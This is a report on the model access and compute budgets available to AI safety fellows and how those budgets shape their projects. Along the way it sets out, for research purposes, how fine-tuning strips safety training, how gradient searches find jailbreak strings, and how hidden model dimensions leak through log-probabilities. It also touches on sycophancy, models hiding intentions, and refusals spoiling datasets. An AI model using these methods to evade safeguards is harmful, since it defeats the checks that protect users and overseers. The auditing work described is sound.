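Before a model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token it knows. If an API returns these probabilities, usually as logarithms, a fellow can calculate how likely the model is to give a particular answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ without waiting for it to appear:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Access to log-probabilities helps with questions about rare behavior. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a million attempts, a fellow would need about three million samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. At 100 tokens each, the output alone would cost about $6,000 with Claude Opus 5.5. With log-probabilities, she could run the prompt and answer through the model once and calculate the answer's probability. That probability would cover only the exact wording, though, and a model can express the same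 dangerous idea in many ways.

Log-probabilities also make ordinary tests less noisy, as Charnock and colleagues note. On a multiple-choice question, for example, a fellow can read the probability of each option instead of sampling dozens of answers.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can see its token probabilities. Providers of closed models decide whether to return them, and they have a reason to be careful. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture. In its last step, a typical language model multiplies a list of $d$ internal numbers, $h$, by a fixed matrix $W$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

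$$z = Wh$$

The vocabulary might have 100,000 tokens, but the scores can vary in only $d$ independent ways. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can work out $d$, which the developer may consider a trade secret.

### Fine-tuning through an API

A provider can let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them its parameters. The customer uploads examples, and the provider uses its own machines to train a private version that the customer can query. A fellow could use this to test how easily a customer can undo a model's safety training. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed a model's safeguards almost entirely.

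OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026. On July 2, OpenAI also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers won't be able to start new training jobs.

A fellow with a new account can't fine-tune OpenAI's models. She might be able to through her program's account if the program has used fine-tuned models regularly, but a fellow who starts in January 2027 will have at most a few days to do so. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will work until OpenAI retires the base model.

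The choice of models was already poor. In May 2026, a user in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that only GPT-4.1 models were available for ordinary fine-tuning and only o4-mini for RL. A reply in another thread, *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), confirmed that OpenAI's documentation didn't list the GPT-5 family as supported. OpenAI had announced in April that it would shut down o4-mini in October.

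GPT-4.1 scores 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6. So a fellow with enough GPUs can now download and fine-tune a much stronger model than the one OpenAI offered for fine-tuning.

Anthropic doesn't offer fine-tuning through its own API. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) refers researchers to a fine-tuning preview on Amazon Bedrock. Amazon announced the preview in 2024 for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model now several generations old.

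### Versions that don't refuse

Companies can also give evaluators a "helpful-only" version of a model, which answers requests that the public version would refuse. A fellow with this version could study how much damage a determined person could do after getting past the model's refusals. With the public version, she can't easily tell whether the model scored low because it lacks a dangerous skill or because it refused to answer.

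Charnock and colleagues describe helpful-only models as a way to estimate the upper limit of a model's dangerous capabilities, but they also give a reason to restrict them, which is that a malicious evaluator could use one to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer them through their researcher access programs or announce them as a benefit for fellows. A fellow can make a rough equivalent by fine-tuning the refusals out of an open-weight model, often for a few dollars, but she would be measuring that model's capabilities, and a closed model might be more capable.

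### Parameters and activations

With white-box access, a fellow can investigate whether a model has information that its answers don't reveal. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. She can compare its answers to many users, but she can't try every possible conversation. With white-box access, she can also train a simple classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's internal activations. If the classifier fails, Casper and colleagues argue, she has stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to the user's politics.

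The classifier would probably succeed, because a capable model is likely to represent the politics a user mentions whether or not its answers flatter her. The auditor would then need further experiments, such as removing that information from the activations and checking whether the answers change. The classifier could also fail because it was too simple. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

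Fellows can do all of this themselves with open-weight models. For closed models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to internals as highly limited and at the developer's discretion. The developer could provide what *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls "de facto white-box" access, which lets outsiders run arbitrary procedures on a model without copying its parameters.

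### Training data and unreleased models

To find out why a model behaves as it does, a fellow may need its training data, its training code or its developer's internal test results. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access. They cite two audits that found previously overlooked hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used training datasets. The audits were possible because the datasets were open to inspection. Companies rarely share theirs. A fellow who downloads an open-weight model usually gets the parameters without the training data, although some research groups publish both.

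Access to an unreleased model helps evaluators judge whether the company should release it. *Frontier AI Auditing* names the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute, and the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research as organizations that have had deeper access to companies' systems, including through tests before release. Even these organizations may have little time with a model, and according to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. To take part, a fellow would have to be working with one of these organizations when it had access, on a test that was ready to run.

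### What the company programs promise

OpenAI's fellows work at Constellation in Berkeley or remotely. They have mentors at the company but no access to its internal systems. OpenAI prioritizes subjects such as agent oversight and severe misuse, for which deeper access could be very useful, but its fellows have to study them mostly through the API or on open-weight models.

Anthropic's rules have become a little looser. At launch, Anthropic required every project to use public APIs and open-source models. Fellows weren't employees and didn't work from the company's offices, though they could visit regularly. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic wrote that fellows would "primarily" use external infrastructure, which allows exceptions but doesn't promise any.

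Fellows' work has sometimes involved Anthropic's own systems, as in Wen and colleagues' test on Claude Sonnet 4 and the smart-contract runs on Mythos Preview. A fellow in an earlier cohort developed a way to block whole classes of new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) using only a few examples. Anthropic says this work was a key component of its safeguards for models released under ASL-3, one of its stricter safety levels.

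Not every fellow needed internal access for this, because employees could run a test and share the result. A fellow whose mentor works at the company may therefore be able to answer questions she couldn't investigate alone. But she would depend on the mentor's time, and the company would probably want a say in what she published.

MATS fellows can also have mentors from AI companies. In the autumn 2026 empirical track, the Anthropic mentors share an application process and infrastructure, and Google DeepMind staff lead projects on subjects such as monitoring models through their activations. MATS doesn't promise access to either company's internal models. Fellows with Google DeepMind mentors might work on Gemma 4, whose parameters the company has released.

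### Free credits for outside researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic both give API credits to researchers outside their fellowships. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 to spend within 12 months on any of its publicly available models. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be actively affiliated with a university or other research organization, or belong to a nonprofit that does research. A fellow without a university post might qualify through her program. She can't transfer the credits if she moves to another institution.

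OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and the credits arrive about four to six weeks after a review ends. A fellow who applied at the start of MATS's 12-week program in January 2027 would probably get the credits in April or May, when the program was over or nearly over. OpenAI doesn't top up grants, but researchers can apply again and report their progress.

Anthropic also gives $1,000 in credits, or more in rare cases, for work on safety and alignment topics that it considers high priority. It reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, so a fellow waits five weeks at most. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and replies only to successful ones. A program with many researchers can apply as a single organization and divide the credits among them.

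These grants make little difference to a well-funded fellow, since a technical fellow at MATS's winter 2027 ceiling could spend $1,000 in under two days. The grants could help participants in smaller programs such as BlueDot's, where $1,000 is at least ten times a typical first grant. The same amount would pay for running the earlier question set on Claude Opus 5.5 seven times, but not for running the agent test once, even with caching.

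### Usage rules and restricted releases

Free credits don't exempt researchers from the companies' usage rules. A fellow studying jailbreaks might send thousands of requests for dangerous information and look like someone who wants to misuse the model. If OpenAI suspends her account, she has to appeal through its help center. In a 12-week program, even a two-week suspension could ruin an experiment.

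Anthropic takes action when an organization's prompts break its rules too often. So if a program puts all its fellows on one account, as Anthropic recommends for shared credits, one fellow's jailbreak experiment could interrupt the others' work. A separate account for risky projects might reduce this danger.

Anthropic can make an exception for researchers who already work closely with one of its employees. The employee starts an internal approval process, and Anthropic labels the researcher's account if it approves the request. Anthropic's own fellows and MATS fellows with Anthropic mentors seem well placed to ask, while equally careful researchers in other programs may have no one to ask. Anthropic suggests that people working specifically on jailbreaks apply to its bug bounty program, which pays researchers who find weaknesses in its safeguards.

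Refusals can also get in the way of harmless parts of a project. In the invented project on bad medical advice, the fellow needed 5,000 subtly wrong answers, and a model might decline to write them or might add warnings that spoiled the data. She could instead use an existing dataset or have an open-weight model write the answers.

Developers release some models to the public only in a restricted form and give the full version to selected testers. A fellow using the public version can test how well the restrictions work, but she can't measure what the model could do without them. She also can't study a model that its developer keeps entirely private. Anthropic reserves nonpublic models for very few pre-deployment testing partners. If companies put the tightest restrictions on their most dangerous models, fellows will have the least access to the models whose risks are most worth studying.

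### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors need much more than black-box access. Auditors can test only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Black-box tests can prove that a failure exists, but can't rule one out without further assumptions.

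White-box access helps partly because it makes attacks more efficient. An attacker can add a string of tokens to a harmful request and look for one that makes the model comply. If $L$ measures how far the model is from complying, the gradient gives an estimate of how $L$ would change if token $i$, with internal representation $e_i$, became token $v$:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_i) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L$$

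A 20-token string with a vocabulary of 100,000 has about two million possible single-token changes. One gradient calculation estimates the effects of all of them, so the attacker only has to test the most promising ones. Without gradients, she would have to query the model with each change or find a more efficient way to search.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, including handwritten prompts. But gradient methods often find nonsensical-looking strings that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. Auditors can also look for dormant skills by fine-tuning a model, and use its training data to trace a problem to its source.

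Companies have several reasons to refuse deeper access. Someone could leak the model's parameters or steal trade secrets, and an evaluator who works with several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Deeper access could also help people misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues add that companies may not have enough experienced staff to set up secure access.

Casper and colleagues think companies can manage the security risks. A special API could run an auditor's experiments without releasing the parameters, or the auditor could work in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly employs over 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, to inspect nuclear facilities on site. Contracts can forbid auditors to disclose what they learn, as in financial auditing. For the staffing problem, Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards,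 which would shorten negotiations, and a dedicated employee to coordinate each evaluation.

Some of these measures need more work. Casper and colleagues say that designing a flexible and secure research API is an open problem, since even products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the parameters. Charnock and colleagues point out that secure enclaves, which protect a model while outsiders run computations on it, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

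Casper and colleagues also suspect that companies have less respectable motives, since an audit could reveal weak performance or poor risk management and damage a company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. They worry that weak audits will become the norm and give the public false confidence.

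Casper and colleagues respond to the fear of leaks by comparing auditors with employees, who may pose a greater risk because competitors try to hire them. This argument is strong for professional auditors but weaker for fellows. Anthropic reports that over 35 percent of its past fellows have joined the company full-time, so most haven't, and some of those may well work for competitors.

The number of fellows also affects how easily a company can give them access. If providing secure access took one week of an engineer's time per fellow, providing it to the more than 200 people who have been through Anthropic's program would have taken about four years of engineering time. A company could more easily give access to a few fellows whose projects require it, or have mentors run the experiments.

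When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, all the outside audits of leading models that they knew of had been black-box. A few organizations have since had deeper access, and Charnock and colleagues report improvements such as longer evaluations and access to models' written reasoning. But in January 2026 they still found that access was inconsistent and that evaluators often had days instead of weeks.

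### Whether open-weight models are good enough

Fellows who can't look inside a closed model can often study an open-weight one instead. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model Google had released five months earlier.

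The four-month figure is uncertain because Kimi K2.6's score could plausibly lie from 148 to 159, a range that overlaps with GPT-5.5's. Newer estimates for particular skills are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cyber capabilities, as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's estimate, the real lag would be closer to eight months. But some of the gap on private tests may come from hosting companies that serve open models badly, a problem fellows can avoid by running the models themselves. Interconnects, a publication on AI models, adds that the usual comparisons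 use simple, standard setups instead of the coding tools that models learn to use in training.

For many projects, it hardly matters that open models lag closed ones by a few months. If fine-tuning on bad medical advice makes several generations of open models misbehave, a fellow has good reason to worry about closed models too. With a four-month lag, an Anthropic fellow who starts in January could download an open model in May that is about as capable as the best closed model was on her first day. The lag matters more if she is studying something that only the newest models do, such as hiding their intentions well.

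Open models can also be dangerous enough to study directly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its cyber index, had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. A fellow who runs such a model on her own machines doesn't have to worry about an API provider suspending her account, but she still has to make sure nobody else can use what it produces.

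The main practical obstacle is model size. According to the investor Tunguz, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 5,600 GB, so a fellow would need nine machines with eight H100s each, at about $197 an hour. A $20,000 budget would last four days. Storing the parameters in 4 bits would reduce this to three machines and make the budget last nearly 13 days, but it could change the behavior the fellow wanted to study. Full fine-tuning would take at least 560 H100s and use up MATS's winter 2027 ceiling of $48,000 in about 31 hours.

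A fellow who needs only Kimi K3's answers can use an API, but she won't have access to the weights, which is the main advantage of an open model. To study activations or fine-tune, most fellows will choose a smaller open model and accept a longer lag behind the best models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the best models within a year. For a fellow with one or two GPUs, up to a year is probably a better estimate of the lag than four months.

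Open models have the advantage that nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. OpenAI planned to shut down the original version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, 16 months after its release. After the shutdown, researchers who want to repeat an experiment on that version will have to use a different model. Anthropic makes some of its retired models available on request, at standard API prices.

Some questions depend on one company's training process, so fellows can't answer them with even the strongest open model. In the owl experiment, for example, the preference passed only between models that shared a base model. A researcher would need Claude's base model, which Anthropic doesn't release, to find out whether Claude could pass hidden traits to its successors this way. A fellow also can't use an open model to learn which stage of Claude's training caused it to flatter users, or whether a monitor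 that Anthropic runs on Claude's activations would catch it lying.

Methods developed on open models may also fail on closed ones, as Wen and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 4. Attacks sometimes transfer better. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using white-box access to open models. A fellow needs no special permission to use gradients to find an attack on an open model, then pay for a few API calls to test it on a closed one.

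## Whether compute changes which projects fellows attempt

According to Kane, MATS doubled its compute budget in 2026 "to encourage more ambitious projects". This assumes that a fellow with more money for compute will attempt different work, even if her mentor, skills and time stay the same.

On a small budget, the fellow in the invented project studies bad medical advice. With a larger budget, she might switch topics and pre-train models to find out whether filtering the training data stops them from learning dangerous biology. She might also keep her topic and increase the scale, by testing models with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, or using ten random starting points instead of three. Or she might only finish the same work sooner, since her 81 runs could take about 51 hours on two GPUs but only two and a half hours on 54.

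Faster results can lead a fellow to change topic. If she learns in week two that her idea is wrong, she has time to try another, but by week six she may have to write up what she has.

### The increase at MATS

Kane's remark describes what MATS hoped the money would do, not its actual effect. It is also secondhand, since MATS's calls for applications don't explain the increase. And "ambitious" could refer to topic or scale, or to doing more in 12 weeks.

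Kane's experience is mostly evidence about speed. He made "a lot faster progress" after switching from overnight runs to 32 GPUs at once, on the same budget.

The standard $12,000 didn't keep everyone away from expensive topics, since a few RL fellows in his cohort spent $40,000 or more. Other fellows may have dropped expensive ideas without asking for more money, which MATS's accounts wouldn't show. If a program grants most requests, its official budget mainly restricts people who don't ask, and newcomers may be the least likely to ask.

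The summer 2026 cohort probably had twice as much money as the winter 2026 cohort, but comparing their projects wouldn't settle the question because too much else changed. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process, summer 2026 was the first cohort with centralized application review. Language models screened about 2,200 applicants and scored those who passed. In the empirical track, applicants' research skills counted in full if their experience directly matched the work they applied for, but at only 60 percent if it was distant. A cohort selected this way might run larger experiments on any budget.

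The same analysis describes cohorts of about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, compared with 87 fellows and over 50 mentors in winter 2026. New mentors bring new topics. Models and coding agents also improved between the cohorts, so a fellow could set up more experiments in a day.

Doubling the budget may not have doubled the compute, either, because GPU prices were rising. After a 38 percent increase, like the one in H100 contract prices that winter, twice the money buys only 45 percent more GPU time.

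### What other researchers say

Several studies have looked at compute and project choice among AI researchers in general. Their data come from 2024 or earlier, before coding agents did much of the programming.

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI researchers in the United States in mid-2022 and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. It asked how often a lack of compute had led respondents to reject, revise or abandon a project in the past two years. Rejecting a project is close to changing topic, while revising one is more likely to mean changing its scale.

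Of the respondents, 76 percent had revised projects at least "sometimes" because of insufficient compute, and 57 percent had rejected at least one project for that reason, even if many did so rarely. Compute therefore seems to affect scale more often than topic, but its effect on topic isn't negligible.

Respondents to a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) rejected and abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or available researchers than because they lacked compute. When asked what they would do first if their project's budget doubled, 52 percent chose to hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth chose compute. CSET's longer report on the survey is titled *The Main Resource is the Human*.

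However, people who used a lot of compute were more worried about getting enough and more likely to make it their top budget priority. Something similar probably holds for fellows. More money would matter a great deal to a fellow who trains models with RL, but very little to one who asks a model a few thousand questions.

The survey is a limited guide to fellows. Gelles and colleagues drew on a list of about 31,000 researchers, and under 2 percent answered. Many respondents were established academics, and professors can hire a programmer when they need one. Fellows normally can't, but they can now spend part of their compute budget on coding agents, which do some of a programmer's work. A bigger compute budget in 2026 therefore eases a shortage that respondents in 2022 would have counted as a shortage of talent.

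Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023), in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, found more frustration among the 312 natural language processing (NLP) researchers they surveyed in July 2021. In the previous year, 57.4 percent had been unable to run experiments important to one of their projects because they lacked computing resources. Of the 229 who said how many GPUs they had, 62 percent had fewer than eight.

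Surveys like this may miss part of compute's effect on which topics researchers choose. Researchers at small companies were among those with the fewest GPUs, but they seemed to have the least trouble running their experiments. Lee and colleagues don't explain this, but perhaps these researchers had chosen projects that suited their machines. People who have never seriously considered a large project won't report that a lack of GPUs stopped them from doing one.

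### What researchers publish

Publication data leave out projects that nobody started. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues studied about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 in 25 subfields of machine learning, counting terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts. A 10 percent rise in such terms went with a 1.73 percent fall in the share of a subfield's papers written entirely by academics. In language modeling, the fall was 2.76 percent.

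This fits the idea that academics move away from topics they can't afford, but the share could fall even if no academic changed topic. If companies publish more papers in a subfield, the academic share drops even when academics publish as many as before. An academic who gains access to a company's GPUs by coauthoring with its employees also stops counting as academic-only. Besiroglu and colleagues add that, money aside, universities often lack engineers who can run large clusters, and that academics may see fewer new scientific insights in well-explored areas that companies still want to improve.

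They also found that academics adapted to what companies released. Google published the parameters of its language model BERT in 2018. Between 2019 and 2021, the number of papers studying BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, more than tripled to 65, about 3 percent of the conference's papers. Researchers who couldn't train such a model could still study a finished one, as most empirical safety fellows do today. This is perhaps the clearest example in these studies of resources affecting which topics researchers choose, although the resource was a free model and not a larger budget.

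*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 foundation model papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Foundation models are large models, such as language models, that people adapt to many uses. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

The median accepted paper used four GPUs, and $20,000 can run about that many continuously for ten weeks. Papers on pre-training used significantly more GPUs than those on later training or inference. Papers on security, one of the categories closest to AI safety, had a lower median, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. So most published work in the field, at least by number of GPUs, would fit within a well-funded fellowship's compute budget.

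These figures are less reliable than the size of the collection suggests, because only 16.5 percent of the papers gave a GPU count. The language model that Hao and colleagues used to extract the numbers also missed some. It found a GPU count in 116 of the 312 surveyed papers, while human readers found one in 172.

Papers also tend to understate what a project needed. Hao and colleagues could compare the published number of GPUs with the author's answer for 140 papers. Authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated for 46.4 percent of them and fewer for 15 percent. Respondents' comments suggest that some of the additional GPUs were used for experiments left out of the final paper. A fellow who bases her budget on published papers could therefore easily request too little compute.

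Hao and colleagues also link computing to success. Their introduction says that greater GPU access is associated with higher acceptance rates at eight conferences, but only ICLR publishes its rejected papers, so their data can't show this for the other seven. At ICLR, accepted papers used more GPUs on average, but the distributions for accepted and rejected papers were "very similar". A few very large projects can raise an average a lot. Across all accepted papers that reported a GPU count, the mean was 46, more than 11 times the median.

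Citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with total computing power, which also depends on each GPU's speed. But institutions with powerful machines often have famous researchers and good connections too. Even if compute did increase citations, that would be weak evidence that it changed which questions researchers chose.

### Mentors, skills and time

More compute won't change a fellow's project if her mentor, skills or time already limit what she can attempt. MATS has long seen mentor time as its main constraint, a view that Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues quote in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with her, and 95 percent of mentors said that taking on another fellow would slow their own projects.

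Mentors also influence topics directly. Most often they shaped their fellows' research, but some assigned topics or offered a list to choose from. MATS picks its mentors first and then selects fellows to fit the mentors' specifications. When mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behavior) appeared in 37 percent of that cohort's talks, MATS decided this was too much and planned to correct it mainly by selecting different mentors. A program can change what its fellows study without spending more on GPUs.

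Mentors weren't the only constraint that winter, because money for stipends was also limited. Rocket and colleagues explain that MATS couldn't afford as many fellows as its mentors would have liked. None of this suggests that compute was a constraint.

Other people can also affect a project's topic. Kane says he would have pursued two ideas that others were already working on if he hadn't heard about that work over dinner with other fellows. At weekly meetings, his mentors pushed him to be faster and more ambitious. A program could make fellows more ambitious this way without changing its compute budget.

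Time also limits what fellows can attempt. Far fewer mentors than expected told MATS that the program had advanced their own research agenda. Rocket and colleagues attribute this mainly to first-time mentors who had hoped for more than was possible in ten weeks. More GPUs can shorten the wait for results, but fellows still need time to learn the field, choose a question and interpret their findings.

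Suppose a fellow can design and properly check $n$ experiments a week, each costing $c$, and has a weekly budget of $B$. Her useful spending is then at most

$$\min(B,\; nc)$$

A fellow who can handle 15 experiments a week at $53 each will spend about $800, so raising her weekly budget from $1,000 to $2,000 makes no difference. If she could supervise 30 experiments, the increase would let her run all of them instead of 18. Another fellow needs RL runs that cost $1,260 each, so she can do one a week only with the larger budget. Because the same increase can be useless to one fellow and decisive for another, an average effect is hard to interpret.

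### Whether fellows mention compute

MATS's surveys provide little information about compute. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked fellows what obstacles they faced to a successful career in AI safety research. Over 60 percent named their publication record, and funding came second. Rocket and colleagues also quote six answers from the "other" category, which mention obstacles such as research taste, letters of recommendation and coding interviews, but not compute.

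This is weak evidence that compute doesn't matter, because the question was about careers. A fellow could abandon an expensive project for a cheaper one and still publish a good paper. MATS also asked fellows how much they had valued parts of the program such as mentorship, seminars and the office, but the published ratings don't include compute. However, in a pilot the previous autumn, MATS staff asked one mentor's fellows every week about their compute usage and needs.

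MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. In an unsigned analysis of the survey, the benefit alumni mentioned most often was research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a mentor's reference (21) and one-to-one support from staff (13). The survey may not have offered compute as an answer. The analysis's written conclusion is that alumni named skill less often than connections and credentials, but skill ranks first in its table.

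When MATS surveyed 16 fellows near the end of its 2024 extension, between 30 and 50 percent raised concerns about funding and stability, including compute costs. They were thinking about what they would do after the program, when they would have to find the money themselves. Their concerns don't show that MATS's own budget had restricted them, but compute costs might discourage former fellows from continuing expensive work on their own.

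### Whether a small budget sharpens a project

A small budget rules out some questions. A fellow with $100 cannot pre-train two 7-billion-parameter models, however she designs the experiment, and, as in the biology example, a cheaper test on a tiny model may not answer her question.

A fellow who doesn't have enough compute for a large experiment has to work out the smallest one that could prove her wrong, which is a good habit on any budget. She might find that a single comparison on one small model is enough to rule out her idea, and that a sweep of 108 runs would only have confirmed the result. Extra experiments can also do harm if nobody has time to check them, as Kane found when he tried to run four at once.

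Language model researchers have sometimes found ways to get more out of limited compute. Lee and colleagues mention techniques that made it possible to train BERT in 24 hours on eight GPUs. Researchers with unlimited compute might have had less reason to look for them.

Suppose a fellow has $20,000 and 20 ideas, and one idea in ten is right. If she tests two of them at full scale for $10,000 each, she has a 19 percent chance of finding a good one. She could instead run a $200 pilot of all 20 and test the most promising at full scale. If a pilot recognizes a good idea 60 percent of the time and never gives a false alarm, her chance is

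$$1 - (1 - 0.1 \times 0.6)^{20} \approx 71\%$$

This strategy fails if the ideas only work in large models. If pilots detect just 5 percent of the good ideas, her chance falls to about 10 percent, and she would have done better with the two expensive tests. Real pilots also produce false positives, which would use up the money for the full-scale test.

In principle, a disciplined fellow with $48,000 can do everything that a fellow with $12,000 can, including run pilots. The argument for small budgets is that they encourage good habits. It would be strongest for beginners, who might otherwise run a large sweep before they know what they are looking for. A program could encourage the same discipline by asking for a pilot before it releases the rest of the money, as BlueDot does by starting with small grants.

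COLM, a conference on language models, asks its reviewers to remember that most researchers don't have large-scale compute. According to the guidelines, which Hao and colleagues reproduce, some small-scale results won't hold at a large scale, but others will, and the committee should be willing to bet on them. If reviewers follow this advice, fellows with small budgets have less reason to avoid questions they can study only in small models.

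### Comparing projects across programs

Another approach is to compare projects from programs with small and large budgets. Anthropic planned about $10,000 a month for each of its first fellows, while BlueDot's first grants are usually $50 to $100. Anthropic's fellows have published experiments that cost more than $100, such as the $3,476 search for flaws in smart contracts.

Some of the Anthropic fellows' topics did not require a large budget. Repeating the owl experiment on small open-weight models costs about $28, so a BlueDot participant could afford to study the same topic. The two groups' projects differ much more clearly in scale than in topic. Even if the budgets were swapped, Anthropic's fellows would probably still attempt more difficult projects, because they also have mentors at the company and several months of full-time work, while BlueDot's participants do a short project connected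 to a course.

Even a large difference in topics between two programs may have nothing to do with compute, so comparing only their finished projects could be misleading. In the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort, 44 percent of fellows worked on interpretability, 18 percent on evaluations and demonstrations, and 17 percent on overseeing or controlling AI, according to a reply to a reader in the comments on Rocket and colleagues' retrospective. The reader, who works in AI policy, said that two-thirds of the fellows at ERA, a program in Cambridge, England, would be working on governance. ERA had decided to prioritize governance.

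Topics differ in how much compute they need. In the same discussion, Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor at Google DeepMind, wrote that oversight research generally requires a lot of compute and access to the newest models. If so, a program with a small compute budget might attract fewer oversight mentors. Its fellows would then study other topics because of compute, even if none of them had to turn down a project. Comparing fellows within one program would miss this effect.

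### A study that could answer the question

A program could find out much more by giving larger budgets to fellows at random. Before the program starts, each fellow would write two short plans, one for the standard budget and one for twice as much. She would estimate the cost of each and name the experiment that would persuade her to give up. The program would then assign the larger budgets by lottery. It should make clear that the plans don't affect the draw, so that nobody exaggerates her ambitions to get a larger budget.

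The plans alone would show how fellows expect the money to change their projects. A fellow who proposes the same question in both plans, with more runs in the second, expects the money to change the scale but not the topic. The lottery would then show whether fellows did what they had expected to do.

A fellow who receives extra money in week six has probably already chosen her topic, so a lottery halfway through the program would mostly measure scale and speed. A lottery before the program could detect all three effects, and running both would help separate them.

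To measure topic, the program could have raters who don't know who won judge whether each final project addresses the same question as the standard-budget plan. To measure scale, it could use its billing records to find the size of the models, the number of runs and the cost of the largest run. Published papers would be a poor substitute because many understate their GPU use. To measure speed, the program could count the days until each fellow shows her mentor a complete result, including a negative one.

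The program would also have to decide what to do when fellows without the larger budget ask for more money. Approving every request could leave the two groups with nearly the same budgets, while refusing them all may ruin some good projects. The program could approve requests only in emergencies and record the rest as useful data. Fellows who lost the lottery could receive extra money during the extension instead.

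Fellows who work together can pool their budgets, and those with the same mentor exchange ideas. The lottery should therefore assign budgets to whole streams (MATS's name for a mentor or mentoring team and their fellows) instead of individuals. This requires more people. Let $p_0$ be the share of fellows on the standard budget who attempt a project that costs more than that budget, and $p_1$ the share among those with the larger one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

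$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2} \times [\,1 + (m-1)\rho\,]$$

fellows, where $m$ is the number of fellows per stream and $\rho$ measures how similar their choices are. With three fellows per stream and $\rho = 0.3$, detecting a rise from 20 to 45 percent would take about 165 fellows in total. Detecting a rise from 20 to 35 percent would take over 430. MATS runs three programs a year with around 120 fellows each, and some of them don't run experiments, so it could detect the larger effect within a year but would need longer for the smaller one.

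A third group could test whether engineering skill limits fellows' projects more than compute does. These fellows would receive the standard compute budget, and the program would spend the extra money on an experienced engineer to help them. If they changed their projects more than the fellows with extra compute did, skill would seem to be the tighter limit. Adding this group would increase the number of fellows in the study by half.

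The program could also ask all fellows how often they have rejected, revised or abandoned a project for lack of compute, data or help. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* publishes the questions from the earlier survey, so the program could reuse them and compare its fellows with the researchers who answered in 2022.

The next time MATS raises its compute budget, it could give the increase to half of the streams, chosen by lottery, and extend it to everyone in the following cohort. This would cost less in the first cohort than raising every fellow's budget at once.
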